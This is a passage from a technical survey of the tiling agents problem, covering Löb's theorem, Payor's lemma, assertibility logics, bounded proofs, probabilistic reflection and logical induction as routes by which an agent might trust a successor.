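Discounting is one way to make a utility function continuous, which means that for any margin, there is a number of steps after which nothing the agents do can change the utility by more than that margin. For the generator, 44 steps are enough for a margin of 0.1, because all later steps together add less than 0.1. With a deadline at step 100, the first 100 steps determine the utility completely. No number of steps is enough for the original button, because even after a million steps of waiting, the next action can still raise the utility from 0 to 1.

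According to the forum post, Fallenstein suggested requiring continuity in order to prove that agents in the post's model act well. The same condition appears in a later result about agents that use logical induction, a computable way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

Continuity requires a very late press to be worth almost the same as no press. It therefore excludes the goal of a wine collector whose bottle gets better every year, approaching perfection, but is worth nothing if nobody drinks it. In the comments, the post's author was unsure whether people's own values are continuous. If they were, a flourishing civilisation that died after some sufficiently long time would be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Continuity excludes the values of anyone who denies this.

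The condition is also stricter than some agents need. "Never let the reservoir overflow" isn't continuous, because an overflow after a million safe steps still lowers the utility from 1 to 0. An agent can still pursue this goal safely, because any failure would show up within finitely many steps. That is enough for a satisficer, which only has to show that an action is good enough. A meliorizer compares an action with a fallback, so it must also be able to estimate the fallback's value to within any margin from finitely many steps.

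### Guarantees for κ steps, and countdowns

Parametric polymorphism, in which an agent guarantees its goal only for an unspecified number κ of steps, avoids the paradox for a different reason. In the button example, the standard becomes "if κ is greater than 0, someone presses within κ steps". Everything the theory proves is true for every value of κ, including 1, so the agent can meet this standard only by pressing the button immediately.

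This excludes tasks that take time. If the agent has to spend three steps fetching a key before it can press, no plan meets the standard for κ = 1, so the agent can't justify fetching the key. The designers could ask for a press within κ + 10 steps, but since κ might be 0, the agent would then have to ensure a press within ten steps, which is an ordinary deadline. So the method works better for goals where every step matters separately, such as keeping a reservoir safe, than for goals that require something to happen eventually.

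The reader who noticed the missing base case also described how to supply one. Someone will press the button if each handover moves down an order that has no endless descent. A line of agents that starts at T+7 and drops a level each time meets this condition, and so do the ordinal budgets from the last section. The goal can then stay the same, with no deadline and a late press worth as much as an early one. But the line of agents must end, so a countdown doesn't help with a goal such as "answer every request eventually" if the requests never stop.

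## Other acceptance rules, other logics and limits on proof length

Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's constructions change the axioms the agents reason from. One can also keep the axioms and change what A1 has to prove about A0, use a different logic, or count only proofs below a certain length.

### The program that must accept chocolate

James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, considers a program that may be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or shown the source code of a program Y and asked whether to accept Y as a successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, and every later successor should accept the chocolate too.

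Call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. This definition uses the word it defines, so Payor restates it in terms of finite lines of programs:

Good(X): in every finite line of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, every program accepts the chocolate.

Let the program P always accept the chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when T proves Good(Y). If T is sound, P is good. But P accepts itself only if T proves Good(P), which is equivalent to

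for every Y, □Good(Y) → Good(Y).

Suppose T proves this, and let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that Y isn't good, so it can also prove that Good(Y) has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including Good(Y), so T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is then inconsistent. So if T is sound, P rejects an exact copy of itself.

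Payor changes the definition, using an idea he credits to a forum user who had suggested it thirteen years earlier:

Good\*(X): X accepts the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □Good\*(Y).

Good\* appears in its own definition only inside the box, so Gödel's coding can construct it directly. Let P\* always accept the chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when T proves Good\*(Y). T can now prove:

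1. P\* accepts the chocolate. This follows from its code.
2. For every Y that P\* accepts, □Good\*(Y). This also follows from its code.
3. Good\*(P\*). This is what lines 1 and 2 say together.

Since T proves Good\*(P\*), P\* accepts itself. The proof does not assume that T is sound. It shows only that each new successor will come with a proof, which is all the new definition requires.

The self-referential standard in the 2013 draft approved every action because an action could pass merely by provably meeting the standard. Payor's definition also requires X to accept the chocolate, so a program that refuses chocolate can never meet it.

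If T is sound, every program in a line that starts with P\* accepts the chocolate. P\* has a proof of Good\*(Y) for any Y that it accepts, so Good\*(Y) is true, which means that Y accepts the chocolate and has such proofs for its own successors. But T can't carry out this argument, because the step from "provably accepts" to "accepts" relies on T's soundness. T proves only that P\*'s successor provably accepts the chocolate, that the next program provably provably accepts it, and so on, with one more "provably" per generation.

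P\* therefore applies a more lenient standard to successors than A1 would have to apply to an ordinary machine. If A1's goal is that a reservoir never overflows, A1 has to show that switching A0 on keeps the reservoir safe, and a proof that A0 will have safety proofs does not show this. The naturalistic principle was meant to close this loophole. Payor describes his change as brittle and specific to the problem, since it works only because he could insert a box just before another proof search.

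### Does the program only recognise its own copy?

A program can contain a copy of its own code and accept any program that matches it, a trick called quining. This would let P accept itself but would be useless for building a smarter successor. On his website, Payor describes his result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself, and in the post he asks whether the new definition amounts to more than quining.

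P\* accepts programs whose code differs from its own. It accepts P and every successor that P accepts. It also accepts a program that uses a far better method to search for proofs, provided T can prove that this program accepts Y only after finding a valid proof of Good\*(Y).

But P\* wrongly rejects some successors. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y when T proves that T proves Good\*(Y). If T is sound, this program accepts exactly the same successors as P\*. For P\* to accept it, T would have to prove □□Good\*(Y) → □Good\*(Y) for every Y. When Y refuses chocolate, this gives □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □(0 = 1), which is false if T is consistent.

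*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an earlier forum post, contains a rule, suggested by a correspondent named Wei, that makes this limit easier to see: X should accept Y if PA proves that Y always accepts the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. Payor's rule is equivalent, because the programs with a proof of Good\* are exactly the ones that P\* accepts. So a successor may find its proofs faster than P\*, but it can't accept anything P\* would reject. P\* rejects a version of itself that uses the stronger theory T+1, so a line of such programs can keep its mathematical strength but can't increase it.

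In the comments, a reader objected that self-referential definitions usually have many solutions, so the program might not accept variants of itself built on a different solution, but then withdrew the objection because of Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that two solutions are equivalent. The definition uses Good\* only inside the box, so if T proves E, the two solutions impose the same conditions and E is true. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. Variants of P\* can therefore accept one another by the same theorem that prevents P from accepting itself.

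### Payor's lemma

Payor also found a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma is that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true by elementary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by recording and chaining.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). T has proved line 4, so by recording it proves that line 4 has a proof.
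6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem could not. But *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma's proof needs no specially constructed sentence like L and doesn't use the fact that T proves □φ → □□φ. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* reports that arguments for cooperation that use the lemma are about a third as long as those that use Löb's theorem.

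These arguments concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that several programs can read one another's code, and let x be "every program cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, the statement that if x has a proof, then x is true. T can prove from their code that □(□x → x) → x, so by the lemma they all cooperate.

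Demski hopes that the lemma can replace Löb's theorem when agents weigh probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail just because one participant uses a stronger theory than the other, even if both are confident that the two theories are sound. The lemma also looks easier to extend to probabilities, since Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. But in May 2026 the LessWrong entry *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version only as a possibility. The lemma also doesn't show how A1 can approve A0, and Payor's chocolate program doesn't use it.

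### Assertible instead of true

To trust A0's proofs, A1 wants to go from "φ has a proof" to φ. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, has the agent draw a weaker conclusion. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. Weaver's axioms include

- φ → ■φ
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
- (for every n, ■φ(n)) ↔ ■(for every n, φ(n))

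but not ■φ → φ. Weaver considers that principle circular, because it would vouch for every justification, including those that rely on it.

A further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The theory can then prove that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible, because the axioms are assertible and so is whatever follows from assertible lines. It can therefore prove □φ → ■φ for every φ, where □ means provability in this same theory. Weaver adds a rule for the agent that whenever φ would permit an action, ■φ permits it too. If the theory's arithmetical axioms are true, the theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, either alone or with any number of ■ symbols in front of it.

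With this rule, A1 can take advice from an equal, which parametric polymorphism didn't allow. If an identical adviser reports that it has proved φ, A1 concludes ■φ and acts. A1 can also approve the lock that runs a Goodstein sequence. PA proves that, for each number, PA proves that the lock will open, so the statement that the lock opens for every number is assertible.

Telling the agent to ignore the box would not work. PA proves "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". Dropping "PA proves that" turns this into "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false.

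Weaver keeps every condition behind Löb's theorem, and ■ satisfies them too. He gives up the general step from "provable" or "assertible" to "true". For statements that contain ■, he also gives up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. With that law, the theory would prove ■(0 = 1), and Weaver's rule would permit every action. To see why, take a sentence λ that means "λ is not assertible". If λ held, the first axiom would make it assertible, which contradicts its meaning, so the theory proves ¬λ, and hence ■¬λ. By excluded middle, λ would be either assertible or not. If it were, both λ and ¬λ would be assertible, and so would 0 = 1. If it were not, λ would be true, which contradicts ¬λ, and from a contradiction the theory would again prove ■(0 = 1).

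The inability to infer φ from ■φ matters once A0 can act for itself. If A0 acts only after proving that its action achieves G, A1 can conclude only ■G, and A1's own builder only ■■G. Weaver's solution uses unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action leads to G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front, the second needs κ₂ copies, and so on. No infinite sequence of ordinary natural numbers can keep decreasing, but any single proof mentions only finitely many of the κ numbers, so the axioms about them are consistent. Weaver assumes that his earlier results carry over to this theory. He calls the solution nonstandard and thinks any solution would probably have to be nonstandard unless the problem were changed.

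The solution doesn't prevent endless postponement. Suppose each agent can either press the button or activate the next agent. Each can prove that the next will do one of these, and only with the proof that its rule requires. That is enough to permit activating the next agent, so the agents can keep activating successors forever without any of them pressing the button. Weaver also suggests letting A0 prove theorems but not act, which avoids the problem by leaving every decision to A1.

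### Theories too weak for Löb's theorem

From the 1990s on, the logician Dan Willard studied consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to them because they are much weaker than PA. They have subtraction and division as basic operations, and they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

This weakness blocks the reasoning behind Löb's theorem. Recording and chaining build longer proofs out of shorter ones, and the numbers that code the longer proofs are far larger. A theory that can't prove that these numbers exist can't prove that the longer proofs exist either.

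An agent that used one of Willard's theories could trust a successor that uses the same theory not to prove a contradiction, but it would lose much of ordinary mathematics. It could check that 2 × 6 = 12, but could not prove that a successor's multiplication routine gives an answer for every pair of inputs. Fallenstein's argument from consistency to a safe reservoir doesn't carry over directly, because these theories can't in general show that an overflow would be provable.

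### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Logicians also use the box for knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that Löb's theorem holds for knowledge too if self-referential sentences exist and knowledge obeys recording, chaining and positive introspection. Positive introspection means that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ.

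The usual logics of knowledge have all these features, along with the axiom Kφ → φ, which says that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom by recording, so Löb's theorem implies that it knows φ, whatever φ is. Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping positive introspection. He also drops the principle that an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't, because together with the other axioms it implies positive introspection. His agent may know a valve is safe without knowing that it knows. But if it believes the valve is safe, it can't also believe that it doesn't know this.

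These logics avoid Löb's theorem, but Halbach's shorter argument still works against Ahrenbach's logic of knowledge when γ is "the agent does not know this sentence". The argument needs only recording and the axiom Kφ → φ, not positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can consider sentences like γ.

The argument doesn't apply to his logic of belief, which has no axiom that whatever the agent believes is true. But A1 needs a general premise of that kind to trust an equal. An agent that reasons by proof also can't give up positive introspection, because any theory as strong as PA proves □φ → □□φ.

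### Vouching for short proofs

T can prove that its own proofs are sound up to any fixed length. For any particular k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, where □ₖφ means "φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols". There are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, so T can prove, for each one, whether it is a proof of φ. If one of them is, T proves φ. If none is, T proves that □ₖφ is false. The implication follows in both cases.

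An agent that accepts only proofs of up to k symbols can therefore be trustworthy according to its own theory. The difficulty is the length of A1's proof. Checking every proof of up to k symbols is infeasible even for k = 100. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs that T has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer, and their length grows only as a power of n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Harvey Friedman and Pudlák that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

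One of their programs shows that proving how a proof search will turn out can require a longer proof than the search allows. The program searches for a proof in T, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If T is sound, the program can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, but any proof of this in T must be longer than k symbols.

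Let δ be the statement that the program defects, and suppose that T has a short proof of □ₖδ → δ. By the program's code, □ₖδ also implies that the program cooperates. So □ₖδ must be false, which means that the program defects. This argument would give a short proof of δ, but no such proof exists. T therefore needs close to k symbols, or more, to prove □ₖδ → δ.

To vouch for everything A0 might prove in up to a million symbols, A1 therefore needs a proof that is itself at least about a million symbols long. A1 can't use this method to approve a successor that handles much longer proofs than A1 can.

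### The bounded Löb theorem

A1 would avoid this cost if it had one short argument that covered every limit k at once. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such arguments. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. If T proves

for every k above some number, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]

then, for every large enough k, T proves φ[k] in at most k symbols. Critch's theorem also covers other limits that grow with k, as long as they grow fast enough.

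The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths. It uses a sentence L[k] for which T proves

L[k] ↔ (□ₘL[k] → φ[k])

where m is much smaller than k, for example (log₂ k)².

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most m symbols. T can check that proof and combine it with the meaning of L[k] to prove φ[k]. For large k this takes at most k symbols, so □ₖφ[k] is true, and by the assumption so is φ[k].
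2. Line 1 is what L[k] means, so T has proved L[k] for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only some multiple of log₂ k symbols, which is how many it takes to write k down.
3. For large k, this proof of L[k] has at most m symbols. So □ₘL[k] is true, and φ[k] follows.

The argument applies when T proves once, for all k, that proofs of length at most k are sound, because k soon exceeds the length of that single proof. If T instead proves this separately for each k, the argument fails because the proofs get longer as k grows.

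Critch used the theorem to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let φ[k] be the statement that the program and a copy of it both cooperate when they play each other. If φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. By the theorem, both cooperate when k is large. Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in code could prevent cooperation.

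The same theorem brings the Löbian obstacle back for A1. Suppose T could prove, by a single argument covering every limit k, that an action is safe whenever A0 proves it safe in at most k symbols. For large k, T would then prove in at most k symbols that each action is safe, including opening the floodgates during a flood. A sound theory can't contain such an argument, so A1 has to prove this separately for each limit, at full length.

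Critch assumed that T can check a proof of ℓ symbols with a proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a weaker bound that they prove for a specific theory, PA with names for the two actions "cooperate" and "defect". In their bound, the length of the checking proof grows no faster than the 16th power of ℓ, which they show is still enough for the theorem. They also drop Critch's assumption that T can abbreviate long expressions. The proof assistant Lean checked their proof, which is about 159,000 lines long and was mostly written by language models. About 96,000 of those lines prove the new bound.

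These theorems hold only for large enough k, and under the weaker bound k must be very large. If m is (log₂ k)² and constant factors are ignored, checking a proof of m symbols takes fewer than k symbols once k exceeds 16, provided the length of the check is proportional to the length of the proof. If the length of the check grows as the 16th power of the proof's length, k has to exceed 2^256, or about 10^77. Programs may well cooperate at much lower limits, but this argument doesn't prove that they do for any search that a real computer could finish.

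## Trusting the probabilities of a later and better informed self

Most trust outside mathematics requires less than proof. A patient who lets a surgeon decide whether to operate can't prove that the surgeon is right, but expects the surgeon's judgement to be better than their own. If A1 could trust A0 in this way, it might not need to prove that A0's reasoning is sound. But A1 has to decide before it knows what A0 will think, so we first need to define what it means for A1 to trust probabilities it hasn't seen.

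### When to let someone else decide

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a condition on a person's opinions about their own future opinions, which he called Reflection. Write P₁(φ) for the probability that A1 gives φ now, and P₀(φ) for the probability that A0, its later self, will give φ. Reflection requires, for every number p, that

P₁(φ | P₀(φ) = p) = p

If A1 supposes that A0 will assign an 80% probability to a storm, A1 must also assign 80% under that supposition. This condition fits the Vingean principle because A1 doesn't need to know which probability A0 will assign. It also means that if A1 thinks A0 is equally likely to assign 80% or 20%, A1 must assign 50% now.

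Reflection asks for more than A1 needs in order to hand over a decision. Suppose A0 will forecast storms at a reservoir for 30 weeks, and A1 expects this record:

| A0's probability for a storm | Weeks with this forecast | Weeks among these with a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

A0 is overconfident when it gives 75%, because storms come in only 70% of those weeks, so Reflection fails. Suppose opening the floodgates costs 72 units and prevents 100 units of damage if a storm comes. A0 opens them in the 20 weeks when it gives 75% or 90%. Storms come in 16 of those weeks, so A0 prevents 1600 units of damage at a cost of 1440 and gains 160. Without A0, A1 knows only that storms come in 18 of the 30 weeks, or 60%, so it would keep the gates shut and gain nothing.

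When A0 forecasts 75%, it makes a mistake that loses 2 units a week, but it gains 18 units in each week when it forecasts 90%. Whatever the cost and the amount of damage, A1 does at least as well by leaving the decision to A0. But A1 has to commit to this before it sees the forecast. If it saw that A0 had given 75%, it would correct this to 70% and keep the gates shut. The forum post *Local Trust* describes a similar forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident at 75% but should still make the decision whatever the payoffs.

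This weaker condition is total trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, require it for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E₁(X | E₀(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here E₁ and E₀ are the values that A1 and A0 expect X to have. In the example, X is 1 if a storm comes and 0 otherwise. When A0 gives a storm at least 72%, storms come 80% of the time, above the threshold. Dorst and colleagues prove that A1 totally trusts A0 exactly when A1 would rather make every decision with A0's opinions than with its own. Both are equivalent to A1 always expecting A0's estimates to be more accurate than its own.

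Total trust can still fail for a fairly good forecaster. If A0 only ever gave 20% or 75%, with the same record at each, it would open the gates only in weeks when opening them loses 2 units on average. A1 should therefore keep the decision.

Dorst and colleagues had another reason to look for something weaker than Reflection. Many experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain they deserve deference. Formally, a modest expert is unsure what its own probabilities are. Suppose A1 applies Reflection to Q, a complete list of A0's probabilities. If A1 supposes that Q is correct, it must give probability 1 to Q being correct. By Reflection, A0 must then do the same. So A1 can satisfy Reflection only if A0 is certain of all its own probabilities.

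One repair, New Reflection, requires A1 to adopt the probabilities that A0 would have after learning that Q is correct. Dorst and colleagues object that this is too weak, because A1 could count as deferring to A0 while regarding it as an anti-expert. Total trust is stronger than New Reflection but weaker than the condition that New Reflection repairs.

### What an agent can know about its own probabilities

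A designer can't remove modesty from an agent that can reason about its own probabilities, because such an agent can't know them all exactly. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct a sentence G that means "the agent gives G a probability of less than 30%". If the agent gave G less than 30% and knew this, it would know that G is true and should give it 100%. If it gave G 30% or more and knew this, it would know that G is false and should give it 0%.

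In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed how much self-knowledge is still possible. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth. They replace truth with probability, and their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, the agent is certain that a < P(φ) < b.

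The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to within any margin, but it need not know them exactly. For G, the principle leaves only one possible probability:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3, for example 0.2. The agent is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.1 and 0.3. So it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3, for example 0.5. The agent is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.3 and 0.7. So it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0, which is again a contradiction.
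3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but no interval of this kind settles whether P(G) is below 0.3.

The agent gives 30% to "P(G) is below 0.3", which is just G, and 70% to "P(G) is at least 0.3".

To prove that some assignment of probabilities obeys the principle for all sentences at once, start with any assignment P that follows the laws of probability and gives every theorem of T probability 1. It may be wrong about itself. Now consider all the assignments of this kind that are certain of the true interval statements about P, such as "P(φ) lies between 0.2 and 0.4". At least one exists, because we can read the agent's symbol for its probabilities as referring to P, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true on this reading. Any mixture of two such assignments is another one. If P changes gradually,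 the set of suitable assignments also changes in a sufficiently well-behaved way, because the principle uses only strict inequalities. These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set. That assignment is certain of the true interval statements about itself. (A similar fixed point proves that reflective oracles exist, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult them.)

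The proof doesn't construct the assignment, and no program can compute it. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of any sentence to within 0.1. We could then write a program D that estimates the probability of "D prints 1", prints 0 if the estimate is above 0.5, and prints 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so T can prove what it prints. If D prints 1, the probability of "D prints 1" is 1, so the estimate was at least 0.9 and D should have printed 0. If D prints 0, the probability is 0, so the estimate was at most 0.1 and D should have printed 1. The argument applies to any assignment that satisfies the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to all of T's theorems, whether or not it contains any information about itself. An agent that relied on such an assignment would be uncomputable, and at best computable in the limit.

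The forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, which would require a computable version of the theory and an account of how a self-modifying agent could use it. In the comments, a reader objected that the proof doesn't show that the agent's language can define its probabilities. The language has a symbol for them, but only the reflection principle connects that symbol with the real probabilities.

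The agent's beliefs about G have another weakness. If P(G) is below 0.3, it must be below by at least 1/n for some number n. The agent assigns 30% probability to the claim that such an n exists, yet for each particular n, it is certain that the shortfall is less than 1/n. This violates coherent quantified belief, the requirement in the 2013 draft that Herreshoff's sequence also failed. An agent with this gap in its beliefs could expect someone to press a button eventually while being certain, for each step, that nobody will press it then. That fits the endless postponement that Fallenstein and Soares found in this system.

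### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The natural counterpart would be that if an agent is certain that "if I give φ at least 90% probability, then φ", it is certain of φ.

The statement 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The agent gives it probability 0, so by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore certain of the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the first half is false, but it is not certain that 0 = 1. A proof-based agent with a consistent theory can't argue this way, because by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that its theory doesn't prove 0 = 1.

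The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for probabilities at the step that uses the fact that T proves □φ → □□φ. Here □ₐφ means "I give φ a probability of at least 1 − a". An agent that satisfies □ₐφ may be unable to tell that it does, because its probability might be exactly 1 − a. It can be certain only of □ₐ₊ₑφ, for some e > 0. For example, an agent that gives φ exactly 90% can be certain that it gives φ at least 89.9%.

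Löb's proof would now need a sentence L that is equivalent to □ₐL → φ. To conclude L, the agent would have to derive □ₐL → φ, but because of the lost margin it can derive only □ₐ₋ₑL → φ. The margin e can be as small as we like, but if it were 0 the proof would work.

This removes an obstacle but doesn't show that A1 can trust A0. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not give a positive tiling result. Also, the reflection principle describes what an agent knows about its probabilities at one moment. A1 wants to know whether A0's probabilities will be better than its own after A0 has had more time to think, so it needs a theory of how probabilities should change as an agent thinks.

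### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides such a theory. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. For every mathematical statement, the market offers a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70¢ on day n means the agent gives the statement a 70% probability on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

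Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. In one of the paper's examples, the prices are 90¢ for "1 + 1 = 2", 5¢ for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98¢ for Goldbach's conjecture. A trader buys four shares of the first statement and sells three of the second and one of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the prover has established that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4, and the trader owes nothing on the second statement and at most $1 on the third. The trader therefore makes at least 53¢, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

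A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

This single condition forces the prices to reflect any pattern an efficient trader could find. Otherwise, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a trader could use the pattern to make money forever. For example, if a price kept swinging between 40¢ and 60¢, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, so every price must settle. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10¢ for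 large n.

The lock that runs a Goodstein sequence shows how such an agent can become confident of results before it can calculate them. PA proves each statement of the form "the lock opens if the operator enters n". These statements are easy to write down one after another, so the day-n price of the nth statement must approach $1, long before anyone could run the lock on that number. The price of "the lock opens for every number" does not approach $1, because an inductor's price for a statement approaches $1 only if its theory can prove the statement.

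The agent therefore eventually becomes certain of each case but never of the general statement, so its quantified beliefs are again incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that some such failure is unavoidable. No method that a program can approximate can reserve certainty for what it can prove, be consistent in the limit, and become certain of every true general statement after seeing all its instances.

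A logical inductor can learn to rely on theories stronger than its own. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor based on PA becomes confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But this confidence concerns only consistency up to that length, not the truth of everything ZFC proves.

The market also has to set a price for a sentence like G. Consider a share that pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 30¢. If traders could buy whenever the price is below 30¢ and sell otherwise, they would make money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 29¢ and sells at 31¢ must then do neither at some price in between. With this restriction, the day-n price approaches 30¢ as n grows, which matches the probability that the reflection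 principle gives G. The price stays so close to 30¢ that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below.

### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor trusts its own later prices. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

So if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it considers φ at least about 95% likely under that supposition, even if it otherwise considers φ unlikely. The later day can be tomorrow or day 2ⁿ. The agent doesn't need to calculate its later probabilities, so the theorem meets the Vingean principle.

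The exact statement concerns a sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, one for each day:

E_now(φₙ · w) ≳ p · E_now(w)

Here φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For some small margin δ, the weight w is 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right, but only by an amount that approaches 0 as n grows.

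Total trust in a single statement takes the same form, with no shortfall allowed and with w equal to 1 when A0's probability reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. This sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be the statement "my later price will be below 50¢". If the later price turns out to be 50¢ or more, φₙ is false, so on that supposition the agent should give it 0%, not 50%. With the gradual weight, the agent supposes only that the later price will be very close to 50¢. It can't tell which side of 50¢ the price will fall on, so it gives φₙ about 50%. The agent trusts its later self in general, but it can still do better when its later self faces a paradox.

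Total trust also covers quantities, such as the amount of water in a reservoir. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem for any quantity between 0 and 1 that the agent can describe efficiently. If w picks out the cases in which the agent will later expect a value close to 0.7, the agent now expects a value of about 0.7 in those cases. This is an approximate form of Reflection, so in this respect an inductor trusts its later self more than total trust requires. The approximation makes this possible for an agent that doesn't know its own probabilities exactly.

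The theorem covers only the later prices of the same market. It lets A1 trust the probabilities it will assign after more thought, but it doesn't apply to an A0 that assigns probabilities by a different method. To trust a new design, A1 would need evidence or an argument about that design. A logical inductor also only assigns probabilities. An agent that acts on them needs a decision rule too, and the theorem doesn't show whether the agent would leave that rule unchanged.

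### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

The self-trust theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days, in any way, can add only a finite amount to any trader's profits, so the market is still a logical inductor. Its prices might give 99% to "opening the floodgates during a flood is safe" on each of those days and also reflect complete trust in later prices that will be just as bad.

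A finite loss may not matter to an investor who trades forever, but A1 may have to decide on day 1000 whether to give A0 control of the reservoir, and may be unable to reverse the decision. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because A1 can't tell when its prices have become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the rate of improvement are poor.

Even a small shortfall can make the guarantee useless if A1 is supposing something unlikely. For example, A1 might give only a 0.2% chance to A0's being more than 95% confident that a certain plan is safe, on a day when the shortfall is 0.001. If we ignore the narrow range in which the weight is between 0 and 1, the theorem then guarantees that A1 gives a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.0009 to "A0 is this confident and the plan is safe". Dividing by 0.002 shows that, supposing A0 is this confident,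 A1's probability that the plan is safe is only guaranteed to be at least 45%. So A1 might think the plan is probably unsafe even supposing that A0 is confident it is safe. The guarantee is weakest for surprising conclusions, which are a large part of the reason to build a smarter successor.

### How much computing a logical inductor needs

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates each day's prices in finite time. It combines many traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and includes more traders each day. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true, so its total gain over all days is less than $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the combined trader's orders change continuously with the prices.

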